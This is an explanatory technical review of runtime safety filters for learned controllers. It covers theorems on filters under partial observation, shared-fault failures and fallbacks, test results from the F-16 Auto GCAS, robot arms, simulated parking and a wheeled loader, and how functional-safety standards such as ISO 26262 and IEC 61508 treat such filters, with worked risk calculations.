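*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves under what conditions a filter with incomplete information about the state still lets engineers retrain the nominal controller without repeating the safety argument.

Proposing new commands until a safety filter accepts one is common practice, but it can let an unsafe command through. Suppose a filter tests each proposed command statistically and wrongly accepts 5% of unsafe ones. If the nominal controller answers each rejection with another unsafe proposal, and the test errors are independent, the chance that the filter accepts at least one is 40% after 10 attempts and 92% after 50. Many planners try again after a rejection, so this can happen even if the controller is not malicious.

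The filter should therefore determine a set of permitted commands, and engineers should limit the probability that this set contains any unsafe command. Wan and colleagues prove that this probability equals the risk of executing an unsafe command with the worst possible nominal controller. Here "unsafe" means that nobody has shown the command to preserve a safe way out, so an unsafe command does not necessarily cause a crash.

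For a whole run, the probability of a failure is at most

Γ + Σ*ε*ₜ + *η*.

Γ is the probability that the true state is ever outside the filter's set of possible states. *ε*ₜ is the probability that the calculation of permitted commands goes wrong at step *t*, and *η* is the risk left over from the design, for example in the backup controller. If the calculation involves no randomness and permits only commands that are safe in every state in that set, every *ε*ₜ is zero. The bound holds for any nominal controller, even if developers replace it mid-run, as long as no command can bypass the filter.

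The same must be true of Γ, which is hard to achieve. A camera system calibrated only along the old controller's routes may fail from the new controller's viewpoints, as happened with the averaged calibration in the chair experiment. Engineers can also underestimate Γ by checking each state variable separately. For 13 variables with independent errors, the 95% intervals all contain the true values at once only 51% of the time.

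The second theorem sets a limit for all filters. Take two states that require different decisions, such as an empty road, where the car may coast, and a road with an obstacle, where it must brake. Let δ measure how well the filter's observations distinguish the two states, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). Let *β* be the probability that the filter forbids coasting on the empty road, and *ᾱ* the highest probability with which it permits an unsafe command when the obstacle is there. Then

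*ᾱ* + *β* + δ ≥ 1.

The proof starts with the empty road, where the filter permits coasting with probability 1 − *β*. When the obstacle is present, the filter's observations differ by at most δ from those on the empty road, so it still permits coasting with probability at least 1 − *β* − δ. Permitting coasting with the obstacle present is an error, so its probability cannot exceed *ᾱ*.

If the camera cannot detect a certain dark obstacle at all, then δ = 0, and a filter that permits coasting on 99% of empty roads also permits it in front of at least 99% of these obstacles. Even with δ = 0.9, the filter permits coasting in front of at least 9% of them. Control theorists already knew the δ = 0 case qualitatively, and the new result extends it to partly informative observations.

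Safe operation is still possible if engineers keep such obstacles off the road, or if the filter permits only commands that are safe in both cases. Otherwise, the filter has to hand control to the backup controller.

### When filter and controller share a fault

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables both the nominal controller and the filter meant to catch its errors. The usual example is a shared camera that misses an obstacle.

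A controller and its safety filter can fail together because they share hardware, such as a power supply or clock, or because they rely on the same outdated map. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Safe World Models* about systems in which one learned model both chooses actions and predicts or scores their results. Because the two functions share data and internal representations, they are likely to fail together.

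The obvious remedy is to give the filter its own sensors and software. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes a separate safety layer that guards against errors in a learned driving system's obstacle detection. Such a layer often has less information than the system it supervises. Without lane information, for example, it brakes for objects outside the car's lane. Letting it use the learned system's lane information, under certain restrictions, significantly reduced emergency stops, and the car more often just released the throttle. But the layer then depends on the learned system, and an error in the lane information could make a real obstacle appear to be outside the lane.

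Comparing sensors can also reveal faults. The racing car in *Toward the Cognitive–Physical Limits of Embodied Intelligence* (2026) has a monitor that checks for missing sensor data, contradictory speed measurements and unusually large estimation errors. Depending on what it finds, the car continues normally, slows down or makes an emergency stop. But comparing sensors cannot detect an error that they all share, because their measurements still agree.

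Using different types of sensor makes shared errors less likely, although heavy rain can degrade both cameras and laser scanners. Even a small proportion of shared faults can cancel much of the benefit of a second sensor. More sensors also produce more false alarms, and a cautious filter has to respond to each one as if it were real.

### Fallbacks that are not safe

Handing over to a backup controller helps only if the backup's action is safe in that situation. Stopping is usually safe for a car, but not on a level crossing with a train approaching.

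Most industrial machines can be stopped safely by cutting the power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains why this fails for a two-legged robot, which falls over without power, possibly onto a person. Its safe state is to stand still and balance, which requires working motors, sensors and software. Stopping safely therefore depends on the same balancing policy whose failure may have made the stop necessary.

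Even with a working policy, stopping faster is not always safer. An abrupt halt can knock the robot off balance, and a robot with one foot in the air usually has to finish its step before it stops. Ding and colleagues measured stopping times of 0.3 to 1 second for a Unitree G1 humanoid. The steps before that, from detecting a person with a light barrier to sending the wireless stop signal, add about 0.1 seconds, which brings their worst-case estimate to 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1.6 m/s, the speed the relevant standard assumes, covers about 1.8 m in that time, while the robot's whole workspace measures 3 m by 1.5 m.

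Ding and colleagues also interrupted the robot's communication link 12 times, in four ways. Each time, the robot came to a balanced standstill within 1.3 seconds. These tests show that the stop can work when the link fails, but the balancing policy was intact in all of them. The policy's failure rate is unknown, and no dedicated standard covers this part of a humanoid, so they do not claim certified safety for the complete robot.

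A protective action can also cause harm in a system that was operating safely. On 7 October 2008, a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of its three air data units began sending false spikes in the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The flight control computers checked for such spikes, but spikes 1.2 seconds apart could get past the check. The computers reacted as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down sharply, throwing people against the ceiling. The incident injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. The investigators knew of no other case in more than 28 million A330 and A340 flight hours in which this design flaw had caused such a command.

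## What have tests and deployments of safety filters shown?

A test of a safety filter can show three separate things: whether the filter kept its constraint, whether the constraint captured the hazard, and whether the filtered system still did its task. For example, if a filter is meant to stop a car short of obstacles and the car always does so, the filter has kept its constraint. If the car brakes so hard that the car behind runs into it, the constraint left out a hazard. If the car never reaches its destination, the filter has kept it from doing its task.

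### Auto GCAS: a filter around a human pilot

The nominal controller for the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service since 2014, is the pilot. The system predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity, and compares this path with a stored terrain map. If the path comes too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre.

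When the student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016, his instructor called "two recover" over the radio three times. Hobbs and colleagues report that the system activated at the same moment as the third call. According to *Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article for the US Air Force, the student was less than four seconds from impact. The instructor learned only from the cockpit recording whether the system or the student had recovered the aircraft.

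*1 Sec to Live* (2025), a notice from the Federal Aviation Administration's safety team (FAASTeam) for a talk that July, gives the latest US government count and credits the system with saving 12 F-16s. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, also lists 12 aircraft on its *Auto GCAS* page, along with 13 pilots. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division said the system had saved at least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots when she announced that Israel's F-16s would get it, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). When the count stood at four, the Air Force expected the system to save 10 lives and at least 14 aircraft over the F-16's remaining service life, and the number of pilots saved has already passed that forecast.

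A count of saves is hard to turn into a failure rate because it omits the flying hours and the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The programme's history shows why flying hours matter. Work on the system stopped in the 1990s because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that the data he had received "did not have denominators". He obtained the flying hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or were incapacitated. His findings helped to revive the programme.

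By the autumn of 2010, testers had flown 103 test flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures. If the recoveries were independent and representative, the failure rate would be at most about 0.18%, or one in 560, with 95% confidence. But the test pilots flew at the ground deliberately, so the result is mainly evidence that the manoeuvre works once the system triggers it. The operational saves add evidence that the system also triggers it in unplanned dives.

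Auto GCAS's constraint covers ground collisions, the largest hazard, but not others such as mid-air collisions. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop Auto GCAS, ground collisions account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. Mid-air collisions account for about 24% of aircraft losses. The laboratory has developed a combined system for both and flight-tested it in 2017, but the system needed a suitable encrypted data link between aircraft before it could enter service.

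The record is also weak evidence about filters for learned controllers. More than 600 F-16s had the system by 2016, so 12 saves by 2025 is roughly one per 500 aircraft-years. Pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, but a badly trained neural network might do so on every flight. The same filter would then have to intervene far more often, and in situations that pilots rarely create.

### Why needless interventions are a safety problem

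The designers of Auto GCAS ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Interfering with pilots can undermine collision prevention because they can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up, a recovery with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to do so. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

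The designers judged whether an automatic recovery was "needless" by the time available, which they defined as the time left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. They then rated its timing and their own anxiety. The designers used these results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds. An automatic recovery that starts with less time available than this is not considered a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

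Waiting this long leaves little room for error in the terrain map or the predicted path. Pilots can also choose a mode for low flying that has smaller safety buffers. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a supporting subsystem has failed. A safety case could use the 1.5-second rule as evidence that pilots will leave the system on, but it would have to address each situation in which the system is inactive by other means.

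Hobbs and colleagues list several ways to measure how much a filter interferes. Engineers can count the time steps in which the backup controller is in command, measure how much the filter changes each command, check whether it acts only near the boundary, or compare the sizes of the safe sets. The first two depend on the nominal controller as well as the filter. For example, the braking car's filter never intervenes if the nominal controller always stops 5 m before the obstacle, but it intervenes on every approach if the controller always coasts. An intervention rate therefore applies to a particular combination of controller, filter and driving conditions, so engineers have to measure it again after retraining the controller.

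### A neural network in flight

In 2022 Cofer and colleagues reported a flight test of a neural network for collision avoidance, which was treated as an untrusted function and protected by run-time assurance. In related experiments, a neural network steered a taxiing aircraft. Such tests can show that a network, its monitor and its fallback work together on a real aircraft, where sensors are noisy and the computers also run other tasks. But flight testing alone could not come close to demonstrating the failure rate required in commercial aviation, which Hobbs and colleagues give as at most one in a billion flight hours for the most serious failures.

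### Racing drivers and a learned filter

*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) tested whether a filter can help people without annoying them. 83 volunteers drove a BMW racing car against one slower opponent in the simulator Assetto Corsa. The failure set consisted of leaving the track and touching the other car.

The filter uses a value function that a reinforcement-learning program learned over 12.8 million simulated steps, which took more than three weeks. As in reachability analysis, *V*(*x*) is the smallest margin under the safest possible driving, here the distance to the track edge or the other car. *Q*(*x*, *u*) is the same margin if the command *u* comes first. The filter sends the command closest to the driver's that satisfies

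*Q*(*x*, *u*) ≥ γ*V*(*x*),

where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.9, for example, the predicted margin can shrink by at most 10% in one step. This works like a barrier condition but needs no equations of motion, which the simulator does not reveal.

The researchers divided the drivers into three groups of 25 to 29 people with similar average experience. One group drove with this filter, another with a filter that took over completely at the last moment, and the third without a filter. The two filters used the same learned network and differed only in how they intervened. The researchers told all the drivers that they might receive help, so that expecting help could not by itself explain a difference between the groups.

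Compared with unassisted driving, the smooth filter improved safety and satisfaction without making drivers feel less in control or less comfortable. Compared with the last-moment filter, it improved drivers' sense of control, comfort and satisfaction and was at least as safe. The differences were statistically significant. The researchers regard a driver's control over the car as a matter of degree, and they measured intervention by the distance between the driver's input and the command the car received, rather than by the number of takeovers.

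This is useful evidence that people will accept a filter, and Auto GCAS showed that a filter brings no benefit without that acceptance. It is much weaker evidence about safety on a real track. The researchers had trained the filter on the same circuit, Silverstone, with the same type of car. The weather was ideal, there was no wind, and the tyres did not wear. The filter received exact speeds, tyre slip angles and distances from the game, and the drivers felt no physical motion. The theoretical guarantee also requires a correct value function, and the researchers did not try to verify the learned one.

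### Robot arms that slow down near people

A diffusion policy is a controller that learns from recorded demonstrations. It generates a short sequence of actions by refining random noise step by step. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) observe that such policies tend to fail in situations that their demonstrations did not cover. A filter that pushes a robot arm aside to avoid a person can create such a situation.

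The PACS filter changes only the arm's speed. It turns each sequence of actions from the policy into a path and checks up to a thousand times a second whether the arm could still stop along that path before any contact that the safety rule forbids. If not, it brakes. The policy does not receive the arm's speed as an input, so slowing the arm does not give the policy unfamiliar inputs.

Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real robot arm in three tasks. In the first, the arm sorted blocks while a person reached for others on the same table. In the second, it took blocks from a person's hand, and in the third, it put a fork into a mouth. They also tested SmolVLA, a model that generates actions from camera images and a verbal instruction, on the handover task. Each row of the results table compares 30 runs without the filter to 30 with it.

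| Task and policy | Time in violation, no filter | Time in violation, with PACS | Task success, no filter | Task success, with PACS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 67% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 32% | 0% | 100% | 97% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 41% | 0% | 77% | 80% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 85% | 0% | 63% | 63% |

Every run without the filter violated the safety rule at some point, but a violation can occur without contact. In the sorting task, for instance, the arm violates the rule whenever it is moving and could touch the person, given the limits on how fast people move and how large sensor errors can be. The figures measure exposure to danger, so the filter could prevent far fewer injuries than violations.

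No violations occurred in 120 filtered runs. If these are treated as one random sample, the true violation rate could still be as high as 2.5%, at 95% confidence. For a single row, the upper limit is 9.5%. A safety case would therefore have to rely mostly on the proof behind the filter and use the runs to check that the software implements the filter. The proof assumes known limits on sensor errors, people's speed and acceleration, and how far the arm strays from its planned path.

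Whether the rule captures the hazard depends on the task. For handover and feeding, the rule limits the arm's energy on contact, to 0.001 joules for the fork. That addresses a blow to the eye, but a fork that kept pushing slowly could stay within such a limit and still hurt someone. The researchers used a printed face with a hole for the mouth in the measured feeding runs, and tried the task with a real person only as a demonstration.

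The simulations give more information about the loss of performance than the table, where it looks negligible. They covered three standard tasks with a moving ball on the table, with 100 runs each.

| Set-up | Average task success |
|---|---|
| Usual arm controller, no filter | 91% |
| PACS motion planner, filter switched off | 70% |
| PACS, no contact allowed while moving | 69% |
| PACS, gentle contact allowed | 72% |
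| Control barrier function | 4% |

Braking itself barely reduced task success. Most of the drop came from the different way of controlling the arm that the filter requires. Römer and colleagues attribute that drop to small errors in converting hand positions into joint angles. On the most precise task, success fell from 74% to 34% before the filter intervened. A developer who compared only the filter's on and off settings would miss this effect.

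The barrier function's poor result was due to the policy as much as the filter. The filter steered the arm away from the ball and into positions from which the policy could not recover. The difference was smaller in the real sorting task, where the barrier function succeeded 43% of the time and PACS 80%. However, PACS never leaves the planned path, so it cannot take the arm around something that stays in the way.

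### Parking without collisions, and sometimes without parking

Many learned policies propose several manoeuvres at once, each with a weight. In *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, Jun and Joa (2026) studied a simulated car that could choose among four parking places. They combined four policies trained by reinforcement learning, one for each place, and compared three predictive filters. The first follows only the manoeuvre with the highest weight. The second filters all four manoeuvres separately and executes the one with the best predicted return. The third, their own, solves a single problem to find a safe trajectory with a high likelihood under all four together.

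Each filter ran in 100 scenarios. In half of these, a wall blocked the side that the policy initially preferred. None of the filters caused a collision, whether they planned 1 or 2 seconds ahead, but the number of successful runs varied widely.

| Filter | Planning horizon | Success with preferred side blocked (of 50) | Success with open layout (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-weighted manoeuvre only | 1 s | 0 | 0 |
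| Highest-weighted manoeuvre only | 2 s | 0 | 50 |
| Each manoeuvre separately | 1 s | 0 | 0 |
| Each manoeuvre separately | 2 s | 0 | 17 |
| All manoeuvres together | 1 s | 48 | 50 |
| All manoeuvres together | 2 s | 50 | 49 |

All three filters did equally well on collisions, but with a horizon of 1 second, two of them never completed the task. When it failed, the car typically stopped. These runs are also poor evidence of safety, because a car that stops early and stays there meets few situations in which it could crash. The standard for success was modest, since the car, which is 1.5 m long, only had to come within 1.5 m of a parking place.

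The unfiltered policy crashed in both of the example scenarios that Jun and Joa illustrate, but they don't report its total crashes across all 100, so the number of collisions the filters prevented is unknown. Without obstacles, the unfiltered policy earned an average return of 528 points. With obstacles and the new filter, the return was about 360 to 366 points at the longer horizon. This drop of roughly 31% includes detours that any safe driver would have had to make, so it is hard to isolate how much the filter itself lowered the return.

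Jun and Joa also prove a limit on the loss:

*J*(filtered) ≥ *J*(unfiltered) − √2 γε√δ / (1 − γ)².

*J* is the expected return, and γ is now the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. ε is the largest advantage or disadvantage of a single action, and δ limits how much the filter changes the policy's distribution of actions. The theorem's bound is very loose. With a typical γ of 0.99, an ε of 1 point and a δ of 0.01, it permits a loss of 1,400 points, more than twice the return that the policy earned without obstacles. The measured results are therefore more informative than the theorem for a claim about performance.

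No comparable theorem supports the safety result, because the filter does not guarantee recursive feasibility. A safety case would have to rely on the 100 scenarios, which show, with 95% confidence, only that the collision rate in similar scenarios is at most 3%. The simulator's conditions also would not hold exactly for a real car: the obstacles stood still, the filter had their exact positions, and the car followed the same simple equations that the filter used for its predictions.

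### A wheeled loader on a construction site

In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader*, Roullier, Chevet and colleagues (2026) put a predictive filter on a 23-tonne Caterpillar loader. The machine bends in the middle and has only satellite positioning, a steering-angle sensor and motion sensors. It does not report which gear it is in. One learned policy proposes speed and steering targets to follow a path, and another works the engine and brakes to reach the target speed. The filter checks the targets four times a second, using a simple model of how the machine responds.

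The researchers first compared three versions of the filter on one simulated course with several obstacles. The single-step version compares only its next command with the nominal one. The multi-step version compares the whole planned sequence of commands, and the enhanced version also penalises departures from the planned positions of both halves of the machine.

| Measure | Single-step | Multi-step | Enhanced |
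|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 0.17 m | 1.59 m | 1.08 m |
| Average change to the speed command | 1.30 m/s | 0.01 m/s | 0.02 m/s |
| Average change to the steering command | 0.03 rad | 0.07 rad | 0.08 rad |
| Average distance from the reference position | 1.65 m (first 27 s) | 3.60 m | 1.49 m |
| Time to finish | Did not finish | 177 s | 137 s |

All three versions avoided the obstacles, but the single-step version chattered in front of the first one and never got past it. The other two show that the size of an intervention is a poor measure of how much it disrupts the task, because small changes to commands can add up to a large change in position. The multi-step version changed the commands slightly less than the enhanced version did, yet its machine strayed more than twice as far from the reference and took 40 seconds longer.

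Roullier and colleagues then used the enhanced version on the real loader for one production cycle. To make the filter intervene, they placed part of the path 0.75 m from the corridor walls. The loader is 3 m wide, so following this path exactly would have driven its side into a wall. With the filter, the side stayed about half a metre from the wall, and the loader returned to the path afterwards. They did not test the loader in the corridor without the filter. On other routes, the unfiltered policy had strayed from its path by up to 1.9 m.

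A single successful run shows that the filter can work on a heavy machine with few sensors, but it gives almost no information about the failure rate. The run also revealed a timing problem that a simulation might have missed. Commands arrived every 0.28 seconds on average instead of every 0.25, with one gap of 0.59 seconds as the loader slowly approached its final position. The stopping-distance calculation allows for a delay of 0.25 seconds. The long gap did no harm at that speed, but the safety proof does not cover it, and a safety case would need either a firm limit on the delay or a larger allowance.

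The proof also requires the real machine to stay within a fixed margin of the filter's predictions. The researchers set this margin to the largest error in their recorded data, although the model assumes flat ground and the site is uneven. Future errors could be larger. Even if conditions stayed the same, a margin based on 99 runs could leave a 1% chance that the error in the next run exceeds it, and different ground or worn tyres could raise that chance.

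## How much risk reduction can a filter claim under safety standards?

Developers have to estimate how much a filter reduces risk, because no safety standard grants a fixed amount for adding one. They need to estimate how often the controller behaves dangerously, how often the filter prevents the harm, and how often a single fault causes both to fail. The standards determine how carefully developers must build the filter and what evidence they must provide about it.

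### What the standards and rules require

Several industries have adapted IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. The version for road vehicles is ISO 26262. Its first part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), limits the scope to hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. The braking car's filter needs both standards, because a crash of its software falls under ISO 26262, while a camera that cannot detect obstacles in fog, or a failure set that leaves out red lights, falls under ISO 21448.

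The table lists these standards with the other main documents. The entries for ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and the two EU rules are based on Hess and colleagues, and the entry for UL 4600 is based on *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (Loba, Salem and colleagues, 2025).

| Document | Subject | What it requires or recommends for a supervising component |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Electronic safety systems in general | An integrity level that matches the risk reduction needed; formal methods, especially at high levels |
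| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions in road vehicles | The integrity level of the hazard; sufficient independence if another component is to have a lower level |
| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles that are hazardous without a fault | Monitoring and intervention; a controlled fallback when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in any industry | Guidance on monitors, backup functions and limits on the AI system's behaviour |
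| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Logic that keeps the AI system within predefined limits, possibly with a backup function that uses no AI |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous systems | Criteria for judging the safety case, but no process for constructing it |
| ASTM F3269-21 | Aircraft, mainly drones | Detailed requirements for the monitor, switch and recovery function |
| Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 | Approval of automated driving systems | Detection of the limits of the operational design domain, and a controlled fallback |
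| Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 | Machinery | Binding requirements for the design, construction and assessment of the whole machine |

ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), contains the most direct description of a safety filter. It warns that simple limits on a controller's output can be so tight that the system behaves like the limiter and the learned controller adds nothing. Such limits are also usually unsuitable for machines with momentum. For instance, a cap on acceleration would not stop the braking car from rolling into the obstacle. For these machines, TR 5469 points to barrier functions and invariant sets, and adds that a monitor has to switch to the backup while the system can still reach a safe state. This is the idea behind the safe set, but TR 5469 is a technical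 report and offers it only as guidance.

The aviation document has actual requirements. In ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the nominal controller is the "complex function" and the backup controller is the "recovery function". Among other things, the designer must

- build the monitor, switch and recovery function to the level of assurance that a safety assessment sets,
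- quantify all delays from the sensor input to the end of the recovery,
- define bounds that keep the aircraft in a safe state, and a threshold that triggers the recovery in time,
- detect and handle failures of the run-time assurance components themselves,
- ensure that exactly one function is in command at any time.

The analysis of delays that ASTM requires should reveal problems like the wheeled loader's late commands before a machine goes into service.

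The designer must also calculate the system's coverage, which consists of the operating points where at least one monitor can detect misbehaviour and at least one recovery function can keep the system safe. Suppose a car's monitor works up to 20 m/s, but engineers have verified the emergency braking only up to 15 m/s. The coverage then ends at 15 m/s, and the designer must ensure the car never exceeds that speed. The document also recommends setting an acceptable false alarm rate and preventing chattering. It advises against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed controller.

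The second edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, will soon be replaced. The final vote on the first part of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026), closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is still current, but ISO's entry for its first part, *Road vehicles* (2018), lists that part as due for revision. TR 5469 is also current, but ISO and IEC are developing a series of specifications with the same title, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The first part will contain requirements where TR 5469 has guidance. According to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* project page, it will cover safety functions without AI that keep an AI system safe, a description that fits many filters. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial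 intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, was still a committee draft in April 2026. ISO/PAS 8800 was published in December 2024, and ASTM lists F3269-21 as active.

### A filter as a factor in the risk

Hess and colleagues connect filters to these standards in two ways. First, they derive from ISO 21448, TR 5469 and ISO/PAS 8800 a recommendation that developers should monitor data-driven methods and intervene when conditions depart from those assumed. A filter does this by checking whether the system is about to leave the safe set. It doesn't detect data drift itself, but it can still catch dangerous commands that drift causes the controller to issue.

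The second concerns the requirement to reduce risk demonstrably to an acceptable level. Hess and colleagues break the risk down into four factors:

*A* = P(severe harm | uncontrolled) · P(uncontrolled | critical event) · P(critical event | hazardous behaviour) · *R*

*R* is the rate of hazardous behaviour, for example how often per hour the controller fails to brake for an obstacle. Some of these failures lead to a critical event, in which the car will hit the obstacle unless something intervenes. If nothing does, the event is uncontrolled, and some uncontrolled events cause severe harm. Hess and colleagues call *A* the acceptance criterion, but it is easier to treat the product as the rate of severe harm, which must then be below the rate that developers and regulators accept.

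A filter acts on the second factor. In the ideal case it reduces this factor to zero, because the car never reaches a state from which it can't stop. Hess and colleagues say this requires engineers to know the possible states, commands and disturbances completely, and the system to measure them accurately. Since neither is fully achievable, they conclude that a real filter can lower the factor but not eliminate it.

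### Whose control counts as controllability?

Hess and colleagues equate the second factor with controllability, which they define, citing ISO 26262, as the "capability of a system to prevent hazardous behavior from causing harm". However, ISO 26262 defines controllability as the ability to avoid harm "through the timely reactions of the persons involved", possibly with support from external measures. These persons can be the driver, the passengers or others near the vehicle, so a filter does not count as one.

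Controllability helps determine how carefully developers must build the filter. Under ISO 26262, they rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability. Tables convert the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least strict) to D (strictest). Events with a low enough rating need only ordinary quality management. If developers counted the filter towards controllability, its expected success would lower the level and relax the requirements meant to ensure that success.

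An example from BMW shows where the filter belongs in the calculation. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe the methods behind the company's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In one of their simplified examples, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. They assume that this happens once every 50 hours, that a collision is certain if the system does not react, and that one collision in ten is fatal. Without a reaction, there would be 0.002 deaths per hour. They allow 10⁻⁹ per hour for this scenario, so the system may fail to react in at most

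10⁻⁹ / (0.02 · 0.1) = 5·10⁻⁷

of these encounters, or one in two million. The probability of a collision stays at 1, because the stopped car will not move out of the way. The emergency braking system lowers the probability of the hazardous behaviour instead, and it has to meet the level the tables assign, here ASIL B.

The product is the same whichever factor the filter changes, so Hess and colleagues' formula still works as a risk estimate. But it cannot justify a better controllability rating under ISO 26262.

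A filter can improve controllability in the standard's sense if it keeps the machine's behavior within what a person can handle. Werling and colleagues give the example of a lane-keeping assistant that might suddenly steer hard. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel could not correct this, so the hazard requires an ASIL D safety mechanism. A simple limit on the steering force is enough, and it needs no cameras. Drivers can usually correct errors within the limit, so the lane-keeping function then typically needs only ordinary quality management. This depends on an attentive driver, so it does not apply to a car whose driver is reading.

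### Working the numbers

Suppose the braking car's nominal controller fails to brake for an obstacle once in 100 hours. One such failure in ten leads to a critical event, nobody on board can intervene, and half of the resulting collisions cause severe harm. Without a filter, the rate of severe harm is

0.5 · 1 · 0.1 · 10⁻² = 5·10⁻⁴ per hour,

or one case every 2,000 hours. A filter that misses one critical event in 10,000 reduces this to 5·10⁻⁸ per hour.

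This assumes that the filter is equally likely to miss any critical event. But suppose 1% of critical events come from a fault that also disables the filter, such as a shared camera that misses the obstacle. The filter handles none of these, so the uncontrolled share is 0.01 + 0.99 · 0.0001, or about 1%. The rate of severe harm is now 5·10⁻⁶ per hour, a hundred times as high as before.

| Filter | Share of critical events left uncontrolled | Severe harm per hour | Average time between cases |
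|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 5·10⁻⁴ | 2,000 hours |
| Misses 1 in 10,000, no shared faults | 0.01% | 5·10⁻⁸ | 20 million hours |
| Misses 1 in 10,000, 1% shared faults | 1.01% | 5·10⁻⁶ | 200,000 hours |
| Misses none, 1% shared faults | 1% | 5·10⁻⁶ | 200,000 hours |
| Misses 1 in 10,000, 0.01% shared faults | 0.02% | 1·10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

With 1% shared faults, even a filter that otherwise never fails brings almost no further improvement. Giving the filter its own sensor would help far more.

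Werling and colleagues judge whether a rate is acceptable by a positive risk balance, which requires the system to cause fewer injuries per hour than human drivers do in the same conditions, by a chosen safety factor. Their illustrative figure for human drivers is 1.5·10⁻⁷ severe or fatal injuries per hour. The filter would leave the rate at a third of this figure if there were no shared faults, but at more than 30 times this figure with 1% shared faults.

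The formula also leaves out the harm the filter itself causes. Suppose the filter brakes hard for no reason once in 10,000 hours, and one such stop in 1,000 ends in a severe rear-end collision. This adds 10⁻⁷ severe collisions per hour, twice the risk that remains when there are no shared faults. Werling and colleagues therefore treat needless braking as a separate hazard with its own safety requirement and integrity level.

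### What an integrity level does and does not establish

IEC 61508 has its own scale, the safety integrity level (SIL), which links the failures allowed to how strict the development process must be.

| Level | Probability of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
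| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The first measure applies to functions that have to act no more than about once a year. In the example, a critical event occurs every 1,000 hours, so a private car that runs for 400 hours a year needs the filter 0.4 times a year. If the filter misses one critical event in 10,000, it is on the border between SIL 3 and SIL 4. A taxi that runs for 4,000 hours a year needs its filter four times a year, so the hourly measure applies.

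For software, the standards prescribe design, review and test methods that have worked in past projects, with stricter methods at higher levels. Software can therefore reach a level without anyone having measured the corresponding failure rate. Werling and colleagues note that there is no broadly accepted statistical method for validating software reliability. Engineers can, however, calculate the rate of random hardware failures from data on the parts.

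The emergency braking in BMW's example must fail no more than once in two million encounters, yet ISO 26262 assigns it ASIL B, the second-lowest of four levels. Meeting every ASIL B requirement would not show that the braking is this reliable, so the developer would need other evidence. Werling and colleagues also find ISO 26262 hard to apply to perception, because developers are expected to fix every error they discover. A camera system will always miss some obstacles, so developers have to estimate how many and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

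### When one channel may be perfect

The calculation without shared faults multiplied the controller's failure probability by the filter's. This is usually wrong, even when the two components share no hardware. Suppose both fail only in fog, each in 10% of foggy encounters, and one encounter in 100 is foggy. Each component then fails in one encounter in 1,000, and the product is one in a million. But even if their failures within fog are independent, both fail together in 0.01 · 0.1 · 0.1, or one in 10,000 encounters. The product underestimates the probability of joint failure by a factor of 100 because the same conditions are difficult for both components.

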